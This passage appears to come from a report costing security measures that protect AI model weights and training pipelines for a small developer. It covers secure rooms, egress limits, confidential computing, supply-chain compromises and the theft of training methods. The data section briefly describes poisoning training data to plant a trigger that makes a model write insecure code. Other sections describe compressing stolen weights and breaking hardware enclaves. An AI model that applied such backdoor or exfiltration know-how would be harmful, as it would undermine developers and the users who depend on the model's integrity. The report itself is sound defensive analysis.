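The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates the cost of a secure facility by starting with the price of ordinary office space and adding a percentage for each complication. For a shielded room of up to 5,000 square feet in the United States, it adds 170 percent for construction, including 100 points for shielding and 60 for small size. It then adds at least 110 percent for security staff, whose duties include watching the builders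 so that nobody hides a microphone in the wall.

The finished room costs at least 3.8 times as much per square foot as an ordinary office, or about $960 at the base price in the Corps' worked example. The multiple falls to 3.3 for facilities of 50,000 square feet or more, so a small developer pays a somewhat higher rate.

The $960 figure is in 2012 prices, and it nearly equals the top of Area Development's range. The US government also tightened ICD 705 in March 2025, with significant upgrades against radio and electromagnetic threats, according to Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*. A shielded room built now would probably cost more than $1,000 per square foot.

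Converting an existing building may also be hard. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warns landlords that retrofitting a SCIF to the new rules may cost more than rebuilding it. IAPS likewise expects security to be cheaper when a data centre includes it from the start. Startups mostly rent machines in buildings that other companies have already designed, so they can rarely plan security that early.

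Government accreditation of a SCIF also takes time, typically 12 to 18 months, and Area Development reports that this could double. A private laboratory following the SL5 draft would avoid the wait, because its own security chief certifies the site. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification provides much assurance.

These prices cover the room but not what an AI cluster needs inside it, including the shielded racks and special chips. SCIF prices mostly reflect offices and workshops, and a room full of AI chips needs far more electricity and cooling than those do. Every pipe and cable that enters also has to pass through the shell without weakening it.

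### The "tens of billions"

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives a much larger figure. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote the proposal for IFP, a Washington think tank. It calls for the US government to study feasibility, build small pilot sites for inference, and then lead construction of full-scale SL5 facilities with industry. Nevo expects the last step to require "tens of billions in funding".

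The proposal gives no breakdown, but the building can account for only a small share. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is planning a classified computing centre of about 329,000 square feet that follows ICD 705, with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling, according to its *Government Computing Facility*. At Area Development's prices, a secure building of that size would cost between $115 million and $329 million. Most of the tens of billions would probably pay for chips, power and cooling, which a data centre of that scale needs even without special security.

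If so, most of the figure is the price of a very large data centre, so it is a poor guide to the extra cost of protecting one. It is even less useful for a developer whose model fits on a single rack. The pilot sites are a closer comparison, but the proposal doesn't include their cost.

### An estimate for SL4

Unlike SL3, which has CMMC, SL4 has no close official equivalent with a known price. RAND's list includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's scheme for approving cloud services that handle unclassified data. FedRAMP High has about 400 controls, compared with 110 for CMMC Level 2. Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate its cost, and the number of controls is a poor guide to it. A developer that rents from an approved cloud provider gets many of the controls as part of the service, so it would pay much less than a provider seeking approval.

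The large cloud companies also run separate regions for classified government work, which come closer to SL5. They don't advertise prices for these regions. A customer normally needs a government contract and cleared staff to use them, and for most startups those requirements are a bigger obstacle than the price.

Adding the cost of staff and a secure room to the cost of SL3 still gives a rough estimate for the 50-person developer.

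| SL4, 50-person developer, average per year over three years | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in SL3 | $2.82 million | $8.77 million |
| More security staff, to find unknown flaws and deal with state hackers | $1.22 million (5 senior specialists) | $4.86 million (20) |
| Engineers for hardware limits and special interfaces | $0.97 million (4) | $2.43 million (10) |
| Larger red team, beyond the SL3 amount | $1.10 million (10 people, 3 months) | $4.06 million (20 people, 6 months) |
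| Guard posts staffed around the clock | $0.53 million (2 posts) | $1.05 million (4 posts) |
| Secure room of 2,000 square feet | $0.23 million | $0.67 million |
| **Total** | **$6.9 million** | **$21.8 million** |

The team sizes below the first row are assumptions. Wages follow the Department of Defense's rates, with guards at $30 an hour, and the cost of the room is based on Area Development's prices. Both totals are about two and a half times the cost of SL3. They come to $137,000 and $437,000 per employee for the 50-person developer.

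The totals leave out the purpose-built hardware and the audits of the code inside every device, so even the high total may be too low. The red team in the high version would also fall short of the attacker, since it works for ten person-years, a tenth of the labour behind a full OC4 operation.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. The low version needs 14 security specialists and engineers, more than a quarter of the developer's current headcount. The high version needs 54, so the company would employ more people to guard the model than to build it. A startup with enough capital could pay them, but it would hardly still be a small company.

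A similar table for SL5 would be guesswork, because SL5 requires chips that don't exist and a data filter that researchers haven't invented. A small shielded room with two people inside it at all times would cost a few million dollars a year, but nobody can price the chips or the filter.

### The cost of working more slowly

Strict security also slows research. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that this delay is the main burden of security for AI companies, ahead of spending on staff or equipment. Brundage gives the hypothetical example of a measure that slows research or product development by 50 percent, or annoys researchers so much that they leave for a competitor. Brundage thinks no company could accept that, because none of the leaders is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. Most individual measures have a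 much smaller effect, but introducing them all at once would be very disruptive.

These protections would slow research in several ways. A researcher trying a change on a protected model has to wait until the code has passed its tests and been signed. Other steps need permission, and a false alarm can lock a workspace until security staff clear it. The cap on outgoing data can hold back results, especially in interpretability research, which studies a model's internal numbers and can produce a lot of them. Restricting who can see the work also leaves fewer people to spot mistakes or suggest better ideas. Safety research may suffer more than other work, since much of it is testing the newest model in many different ways.

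Thiergart made a similar judgement about the practices of secret government programmes. Dividing information as strictly as they do would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The later SL5 draft reflects both concerns by allowing remote offices and keeping most experiments outside the enclaves.

Defending against attackers can also mean losing computing time. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that this complicates the response to a break-in. Isolating a cluster may stop a training run that costs thousands of dollars an hour, so a manager who isn't sure an alarm is real has a reason to wait.

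These are all judgements by people who know the industry, none of whom measured a slowdown. It is easier to calculate what a given slowdown would cost than to predict how large it would be. If each employee costs as much as a staff IT specialist, $203,000 a year, 50 employees cost about $10 million a year. A 10 percent slowdown would waste $1 million of their work, and a 50 percent slowdown $5 million. The loss would be higher if the company missed a release and lost customers, or lower if only a few employees work with the weights.

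Brundage is optimistic that the cost will fall. Some security tools, such as a single login for all of a company's services, have made work safer and easier. Brundage also expects that a well-designed interface to the weights can protect them without getting in the way. This argument is strong for a company that sells access to a finished model, but weaker for a startup that retrains its model for each customer, because changing the weights is its daily work.

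### Whether the money would stop a state

The optimists among RAND's experts thought SL3 would stop even the strongest states, and the pessimists thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If either group is right, SL5 is a poor purchase, because its extra protection would be unnecessary or would fail.

Past break-ins are evidence against the optimists. RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Iran took great care to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel sabotaged it. Brundage cites a report that the attack cost around $1 billion, which is also RAND's ceiling for an OC5 operation. None of these organisations was following RAND's SL3 list, but most of them could spend far more on security than a startup can.

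Brundage answers the pessimists by pointing out that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York. Companies also routinely protect the master keys that website security depends on, though a thief could misuse them for billions of dollars. These assets are easier to guard than a model, because a master key is tiny and does one simple job and a warhead stays in storage, while a commercial model answers strangers' questions all day. The comparison therefore fits RAND's isolated inference centre better than an ordinary online service.

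The pessimists' argument also applies only to top-priority operations, which a small developer is unlikely to face. In a state's routine operations (OC4), an attacker with many other targets may give up on a difficult one. SL4 could therefore be worth buying even if SL5 would fail to stop a top-priority operation.

The experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They agreed more on what belongs on each list than on which items matter most. A small developer has to choose among measures that a large laboratory can simply buy together, and the experts overwhelmingly agreed on only two priorities: modern, well-run basic infrastructure, and confidential computing as the next step.

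## Which protections give a small developer most for its money?

A 50-person developer with $250,000 a year to spend can't afford all of SL2, let alone SL3, which would cost at least $2.8 million a year. It can still buy individual measures from those levels, and some are much better value than others. Most of them require more spending on staff time than on equipment. For that time, the table uses the Department of Defense's figure of $97.49 an hour for a staff IT specialist.

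| Measure | First-year cost | Attackers it stops | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | $16,000 (4 weeks' work) | OC1 and OC2; OC3 outsiders looking for a forgotten copy | Anyone who reaches the remaining copy |
| Hardware login keys | $9,000 (1 week, 100 keys at $50) | OC1 to OC3 attackers with stolen passwords | Insiders; intruders who control a logged-in laptop |
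| Fewer people with access | $8,000 (2 weeks), plus lost research time | Most potential OC3 insiders | The few who keep access |
| Narrow interface in place of file access | $51,000 (3 months) | OC3 insiders and intruders with an ordinary login | Server administrators |
| Egress limit | $16,000 (4 weeks) | OC2 and OC3 attackers working over the network, if the model is large | Anyone who can lift the limit or carry out a drive |
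| Confidential computing | $8,000 (2 weeks), plus $9,000 to $27,000 per chip | OC3 insiders at the cloud company; its other customers | Anyone with a valid login; attackers who can touch the machine |

The working times and the price of a key are assumptions. The ranking is also a judgement, because nobody has measured how many thefts each measure prevents. None of the six would reliably stop a state (OC4) on its own.

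### Copies, logins and people

Deleting stray copies of the weights comes first because the other measures protect only the copies they are applied to. To do this, someone lists every place where training jobs save checkpoints, deletes the checkpoints nobody needs and moves the rest into one encrypted store.

A hardware key is a small device used to log in. It checks the site's real address, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use later. Contractors need keys too, since the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission reportedly got in with a contractor's credentials. A key doesn't help if its owner is the thief, or if malware takes over the owner's laptop after login.

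Cutting the number of people with access reduces both of those risks. Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39 percent with 50 such people and about 5 percent with five. The 1 percent is invented, but the comparison holds for any small risk that is independent from person to person. The drawback is that other researchers have to ask one of the five for help, which could quickly become annoying in a team where everyone trains models.

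### A narrow interface

A developer that sells access to its model already gives customers a narrow interface, through which they send and receive text. The three months of work in the table would give its own staff a similar interface, with a few extra functions such as starting an approved training job or running a standard test. An ordinary employee's login would then no longer be enough to copy the weights.

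Somebody still has to administer the servers, and that person can get around the interface. Anthropic protects its weights with two-party authorization, which requires a second person's approval, among other measures. This costs a startup almost nothing to set up, though somebody has to be available to approve.

A group that studies the internals of models would need so many exceptions that an isolated machine might be cheaper.

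### How much an egress limit helps

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the machines holding the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which flaw the attacker will use.

At 100 megabits a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model takes 44 hours, which gives the defender some time to react. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes and takes about three hours, so an intruder who started at 1 a.m. would finish before anyone came to work.

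A text service can manage with much less than 100 megabits a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 1,000 such users sends out 30 megabytes a day and could set its limit slightly above that.

| Number of weights | Size at 16 bits | Time at 100 megabits a second | Size at 4 bits | Time at 100 megabits a second | 4-bit copy at 30 megabytes a day |
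|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes | 117 days |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 3 hours | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 3 years |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 44 hours | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 years |

The four-bit columns follow RAND's advice to plan for a compressed copy. The last column also assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance. Customers would then get no answers, and somebody would notice long before the 117 days ended. A more patient thief would take a small share and need proportionally longer.

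An egress limit protects less as the service grows. With 100,000 users, the limit has to be 100 times higher, and an attacker could take a four-bit copy of the smallest model in little more than a day. The 70-billion-weight model would take 12 days. The limit therefore does a lot for a startup with a large model and a few business customers, but very little for one with a small, popular model. Brown and colleagues found that compression can shrink stolen weights well below four bits each, so a limit needs a safety margin of at least a factor of four.

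Images use up the allowance quickly. By the same estimates, a user who also receives one picture a day needs about 1.5 megabytes, roughly 50 times as much as a text-only user. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the image and voice generators and limiting the traffic between them, so that the machines with the language model's weights send out only text.

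Developers can tighten the limit further by sending less data. Text compresses better than weights do, so a service can compress its answers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer and combining results before sending them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing one outgoing message per incoming request, using fixed formats, and checking users' identities.

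For a startup, the limit on outbound data will usually be a setting in a firewall or a cloud network. That is cheap, but an intruder with administrator rights can change it, unlike the hardware limits in the SL5 draft. Anthropic described its egress controls as preliminary when it introduced them. Anthropic's systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual, but a 3.5-gigabyte transfer is about the size of a film and may not stand out.

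Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Resistance to compression.** They trained a model further so that its weights would be harder to compress. The gain was only 3 to 10 percent.
- **A moving target.** The developer regularly changes the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker who knows about the defence can largely undo it. In the experiments, recovering a single layer was cheap, but recovering a whole model was much harder.
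- **A forensic watermark.** The developer hides a record of the time and place in each copy of the weights. This took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the mark survived further training. The researchers did not test it against a thief who was trying to remove it.

The watermark is the only one of the three worth a small developer's time now. It can show which copy leaked, though it doesn't prevent theft. A watermark would be most useful in copies the developer gives to partners or customers, as Meta and Mistral did before their leaks.

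### Confidential computing on rented chips

A cloud company's staff control the machines it rents out and could normally read the weights in a machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works on Nvidia's H100 chips. The computer's main processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that no other customer shares. Data is also encrypted as it travels between that processor and the AI chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on the newer B200 chips, the encryption extends to the links between AI chips.

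The weights are not encrypted inside the AI chip's own memory, because the chip has to calculate with them. Access controls keep other software out (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*).

Before sending any weights, the developer can check the machine through attestation. The main processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software it has loaded. The signatures trace back to secret keys that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The developer keeps the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a machine whose reports match the expected values. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, points out that attestation proves what code a machine has loaded, but not that the code is correct. A machine will still pass every check if the developer's own software has a flaw that lets strangers read the weights.

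Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus small fees for processors and memory. For a machine with one H100, these extra charges total about $1.10 an hour, or $9,600 a year. Microsoft seems to charge nothing extra in at least one region. CloudPrice, an independent price-comparison site, lists Microsoft's confidential H100 machine (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*) and the ordinary version (*Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*) at the same $6.98 an hour in East US 2. However, the confidential machine has slower disk access, and the site lists it in 4 regions compared with 28 for the ordinary one.

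**Speed.** The loss of speed usually costs more than the surcharge, and measurements of it vary widely.

| Chip | Work | Effect of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Answering requests | 4 to 8 percent less output | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, rented from Google | Answering requests | 15 to 17 percent less output | Wang and colleagues |
| B200 | Answering requests, well-configured software | 1 to 3 percent less output | Asad and Grunseid |
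| B200 | Answering requests, standard software on one chip | 35 to 39 percent less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training | 11 to 13 percent more time per step; 24 percent in one low-precision run | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, came closest to a startup's situation, testing two fairly small open models on one rented chip. The ordinary machine produced 17.7 percent more text than the confidential one with the first model and 21.1 percent more with the second, so the confidential machine's output was about 15 and 17 percent lower. They advise setting aside 15 to 25 percent more capacity and then testing with real traffic. The larger model also reached its maximum output with fewer simultaneous requests.

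*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller loss on the same type of chip, and the loss shrank as the chip processed larger batches and longer requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. A startup with few customers may see higher losses because it can't fill large batches.

Asad and Grunseid traced the loss to communication with the chip. The chip calculates as fast as before, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when the software sends hundreds of small commands for each word. Bundling the commands and fixing one slow copying step removed nearly all the loss on a single chip. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, so their lowest figures for the loss are probably what an expert can achieve. A small team that installs standard software without changing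 it could lose a third of its capacity.

At $6.98 an hour, running a chip all year costs about $61,000, so 15 percent more capacity adds about $9,000. With 25 percent more capacity and a surcharge like Google's, the extra cost rises to about $27,000.

The confidential machines that developers can rent are small. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists confidential H100s only in a machine with a single chip, in three locations. Microsoft's version also has one H100, with 94 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it doesn't fit unless the developer compresses it. A model with seven billion weights fits easily. Small models are therefore the easiest to run on confidential machines, though they are hard to protect with egress limits.

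### What confidential computing leaves open

The largest gap is in protection against physical attacks. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, some of it second-hand, to break the protection on current Intel and AMD server processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000. After extracting a secret key from an Intel processor, they could forge its reports and run AI software with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. A developer that relied on the check would have sent its weights to an unprotected machine.

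According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks.

The developer still has to trust anyone who can open the machine. Few people can do that in a guarded data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines there resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install a device inside. A startup that rents cheap chips from an unknown host in an online marketplace gets much less protection for its money, because the host may be the attacker. Some services have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors from an approved list.

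Reading the AI chip's own memory is much harder. Gu and colleagues say an attacker would have to open the chip's packaging, which would probably destroy the chip. They also found the system difficult to inspect, because Nvidia publishes few details and keeps most of the software closed.

Confidential computing also doesn't stop anyone who logs in with a valid account from using whatever access that account has. Criminals are more likely to steal a startup's password than to bribe a technician at a cloud company, so confidential computing comes last in this ranking. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked it fourth for importance but outside the top six for cost-effectiveness. That supports the low placement only loosely, because they were ranking projects for governments and large laboratories as well as for startups.

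### What to buy with $250,000 a year

The following list is inferred from the costs and gaps above, and nobody has tested these protections together. It assumes a 50-person developer that serves a small model from one H100 and rents its machines from a large cloud company, which provides the building and guards.

| Order | Purchase | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and delete stray copies; watermark the rest | 160 hours | $15,600 |
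| 2 | Two hardware keys for each employee | 40 hours | $8,900 |
| 3 | Cut access to the weights to about five people | 80 hours | $7,800 |
| 4 | Updates, logs, alerts and staff training, all year | 1,040 hours | $101,400 |
| 5 | Narrow interface for everyone else | 520 hours | $50,700 |
| 6 | Egress limit that blocks traffic automatically | 160 hours | $15,600 |
| 7 | Outside tester for three weeks | None | $31,200 |
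| 8 | Confidential computing | 80 hours | $18,800 |
| | **Total** | **2,080 hours** | **$250,000** |

The working time adds up to one full-time job, so the developer hires one specialist and spends the remaining $47,000 on keys, a tester and chip capacity. Half of the specialist's year goes on routine upkeep, because attackers regularly get in through software that nobody updated, and RAND's experts rank well-run basic infrastructure above everything else.

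The egress limit has to work automatically because one person can't watch the network at night, so a false alarm may interrupt the service until morning. The tester comes after the interface and the limit so that there is something to test. The tester charges $260.28 an hour, the Department of Defense's rate for outside specialists. At Microsoft's price, $11,000 of the money for confidential computing pays for 18 percent more capacity on one chip, which just covers the gap that Wang and colleagues measured for a seven-billion-weight model.

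The protections on this list should stop a professional hacker looking for easy targets (OC2) and many lone insiders. Ten experienced criminals working for several months would probably still break in.

Some developers should change the order. A developer with a very large model and few customers should set its egress limit before building the interface, since the limit is cheaper and works well at that size. A laboratory that publishes its weights within weeks of training could skip the interface and confidential computing and spend the money protecting its unreleased checkpoints. A developer that can't afford a specialist could have one of its own engineers do the first three items in about seven weeks.

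## What does it cost to protect the training pipeline as well?

The purchases on the $250,000 list mostly protect the finished model weights. An attacker can also attack while the developer is still making the model, by tampering with the data or code, copying a checkpoint, or hiring someone who knows the training methods. Unlike theft, tampering changes how the developer's own model behaves.

The table gives the first-year cost of the usual controls for the 50-person developer. It uses the Department of Defense's labour rates, and the working times are assumptions.

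| Stage | Threat | Usual control | Against criminals (OC3) | Extra against a state's routine operations (OC4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hostile material in the training data | Separate holding area, screening, human review | $63,700 (16 weeks) | $486,000 (2 senior specialists), with no assurance of success |
| Code and dependencies | Hostile code in outside packages | Fixed versions, waiting period, scans | $28,100 (7 weeks) | $2,337,000 (10 person-years of reading code) |
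| Cluster | Takeover of the management network | Separate network, few administrators | $7,800 if rented (2 weeks) | $243,000 (1 senior specialist), plus hardware inspection |
| Checkpoints | Theft or tampering | One encrypted store, checks before loading | $7,800 (2 weeks) | $122,000 (half a senior specialist) |
| Release | Stolen publishing credentials | Short-lived credentials, second approver | $3,900 (1 week) | $203,000 (1 staff specialist) |
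| **Total** | | | **$111,300** | **$3.4 million** |

Protecting the training pipeline against criminals takes a little more than half of one full-time job, or about 4 percent of the low estimate for SL3. A developer that already employs five security specialists could assign the work to them. The extra work to protect against a state costs about half the low estimate for SL4, although the staff in that estimate could do some of it.

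### Data

Developers collect training data from web pages, public datasets and paid contractors, and an attacker can plant material through any of these sources. This is called data poisoning. The planted examples might teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Ordinary tests may miss the problem because the model otherwise behaves normally.

The cheapest control is to record where each file came from and its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This detects tampering after the download, but not poisoning that happened before it.

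The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further in screening outside data. The screening takes place in an area physically separate from the developer's internal systems and covers every format the model can read, including code, audio and video. People then review what the software flagged, or a sample of it if there is too much.

Human review can cost far more than the software. Suppose the software flags 1 percent of documents and a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged document. For a million documents, a plausible amount for retraining an existing model, the review takes 333 hours and costs $32,500, about half of the table's figure for data. For a billion web documents, it would cost $32.5 million and take 160 people a year. A startup that retrains someone else's model can therefore afford to check its own data, but it inherits any poison in the data used to train the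 original model.

Even this screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, who may design data to fool the screening software or the AI models that some developers use to review code. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to invest in research on better detection, which is still an unsolved problem. The $486,000 in the table would pay for two people to do this research.

Criminals are probably less of a concern at this stage, since a stolen password is easier to sell than a hidden flaw in someone else's model.

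### Code and dependencies

Most AI developers write in Python and install free packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of code. Installing one package may also install dozens of others. Each usually runs with the same permissions as the developer's own code, so a malicious package can read any passwords, data or weights that the code can access.

In March 2026, attackers used this route against LiteLLM, a popular package that connects applications to AI services. The hacking group TeamPCP had compromised the security scanner Trivy on 19 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. LiteLLM depended on Trivy, and the compromise exposed a credential for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers used to release versions that collected passwords, keys and files from the machines that installed them.

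According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning came 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the hostile versions of LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems, so there were fewer victims than downloads. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were set to take the latest version automatically.

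One victim was Mercor, a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, but it is unclear how the gang got it.

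Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article cites a Wired report that the attackers may have obtained leading laboratories' training methods. If so, an attack that began with a free security tool spread through a free package and a supplier to expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

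Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Its developers had accidentally published a master key in May and noticed the mistake but never revoked the key, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). An attacker used it to steal two engineers' credentials. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in the office, but that same week the team had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish, so that it could release more often. The attacker started the release with one engineer's credentials and approved it with the other's. The new version also stole credentials and could load further code from outside, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026).

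Another case came closer to the weights because it involved PyTorch Lightning, a package that developers use to train models and run on the machines that hold their training data and checkpoints. OSV's security advisory, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPI Package Versions* (2026), reports that in April the package's maintainers found code in some versions that appeared to collect credentials.

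Two free settings would have kept out both hostile LiteLLM releases. A lock file makes the installer accept only exact versions with known fingerprints. A waiting period rejects any version published in, for example, the last three days, and PyPI blocked both LiteLLM releases within three hours. The waiting period needs an exception for security fixes, because SL3 allows only two days for critical updates on personal devices. The $28,100 in the table covers setting up these controls and four hours a week of scanning packages and approving updates.

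A waiting period helps only if somebody else finds the problem in time. State attackers can hide a subtle flaw in a package and leave it unused for years, so a developer defending against them has to examine the code itself.

### Why small teams depend most on other people's security

A large laboratory can keep its own copies of important packages, pay people to read them, and write replacements for those it doesn't trust. A 50-person developer can do little of this. Suppose it uses 200 outside packages averaging 20,000 lines each, and a senior specialist can review 200 lines an hour. Reading everything once would take 20,000 hours and cost $2.3 million. Much of the code would have changed by the time the reviewers finished, and they might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

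A team can avoid most of this cost by running fewer packages on machines near the weights. If only a tenth of the code runs there, reviewing it costs $234,000.

For the rest, a small team relies on volunteers, companies it has no contract with, and PyPI, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. PyPI's report on the March attack credits the work to two security specialists whose jobs are supported by an outside funder, Alpha-Omega. If that funding stopped, every small developer that installs packages from PyPI would be less safe, even though its own security budget would not change.

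Large companies' packages get hijacked too. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework package in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). But a large company has more people to deal with the consequences. After the March attack, the security company Sonatype advised victims to replace every password and key that might have leaked, search for other malware and consider rebuilding the affected machines. That work could take weeks at a startup with one security specialist.

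These attacks also don't require much skill. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through outside software as feasible even for amateurs (OC1). They considered hardware tampering much harder for weak attackers because it takes physical access or connections in manufacturing.

### Cluster, checkpoints and release

Small controllers in a cluster's servers let administrators restart machines and replace their built-in software remotely. An attacker who takes over the network connecting these controllers can spread through the whole cluster. FAI, the think tank that compared existing security standards with the needs of AI data centres, recommends isolating this network and protecting it as strictly as anything else the developer owns. It also warns that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the traffic between AI chips.

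A developer that rents its machines leaves most of this to the cloud company, but it still has to secure its own cloud accounts and the software that assigns jobs to machines. The table allows two weeks for that work. A developer with its own cluster might need three months, at a cost of $50,700.

An owner defending against a state also has to consider whether the hardware was tampered with before it arrived. The SL5 draft requires developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and to inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays. There is no published price for doing this to an AI cluster. A startup that rents its hardware can't do these checks itself, so it has to trust the cloud company's.

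A 30-day training run that saves a checkpoint every three hours produces 240 copies of the weights. Keeping only the latest five and one from each week would leave about nine, which is usually enough to recover from a crash.

An attacker can also alter a checkpoint. If training resumes from the altered copy, the change may survive into the finished model. To prevent this, the developer can record a fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, then confirm that the checkpoint still matches before loading it. The developer has to store the fingerprints where someone with access to the checkpoints can't change them. FAI found that existing standards don't adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them, so a developer could pass a conventional audit with both badly protected.

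The main risk at release is that someone steals the publishing credentials and replaces the developer's software or model. PyPI recommends credentials that expire soon after use, which would have made the credential stolen in March much less useful. Requiring a second person's approval also helps if the approval depends on a device the attacker can't reach over the network. The October attack bypassed an approval requirement that relied only on logins.

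Defending a release against a state takes more work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which separate machines turn the same source code into a program and the developer compares the results. A difference may mean someone has tampered with one of the machines. This works for software but is hardly practical for weights, because repeating a training run costs about as much as the first run and rarely produces exactly the same numbers.

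### Methods that leave in someone's head

A researcher who moves to a competitor can take the developer's training methods along without copying a file. In a July 2026 RAND study of this problem, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", a term that includes model design, ways of cleaning data, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply.

Such methods can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves a rival's computing needs would therefore be worth about eight months of average progress, if the rival has the chips and engineers to use it.

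The study lists 44 ways to steal these methods. RAND's earlier work on weights supplied 38 of them. The other six are:

- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals the methods;
- learning them from former employees;
- drawing them out of staff in conversation;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- doing the same from inside;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, chat messages and people's memories. Many are also so small that a limit on outgoing data would not stop them from leaking. Participants in the study said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

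The study's five levels of protection match the five attacker tiers. Each level assumes that the developer already has the corresponding protection for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection on the network and important computers; private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it; encrypted disks; exit procedures for departing staff |
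| 3 | Labels on sensitive documents; formal divisions between projects; no personal devices for research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Isolated networks; encryption between projects; no AI coding assistants that run outside the developer's systems; limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | Work only at approved sites; nobody in more than one of the most secret projects; living quarters on site |

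The first two levels are close to what a well-run company does anyway, and the experts largely agreed on them. A developer that has met SL2 for its weights has already done much of the work they require. The third level resembles practice at defence contractors, but it takes time from everyone on the research team. If labels and access requests take each of 50 employees one hour a week, the developer loses about $253,000 of work a year, more than twice the cost of the five technical stages against criminals.

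Level 4 could be much more disruptive. Engineers who rely on an online coding assistant would have to stop using it or run a model on the company's own chips.

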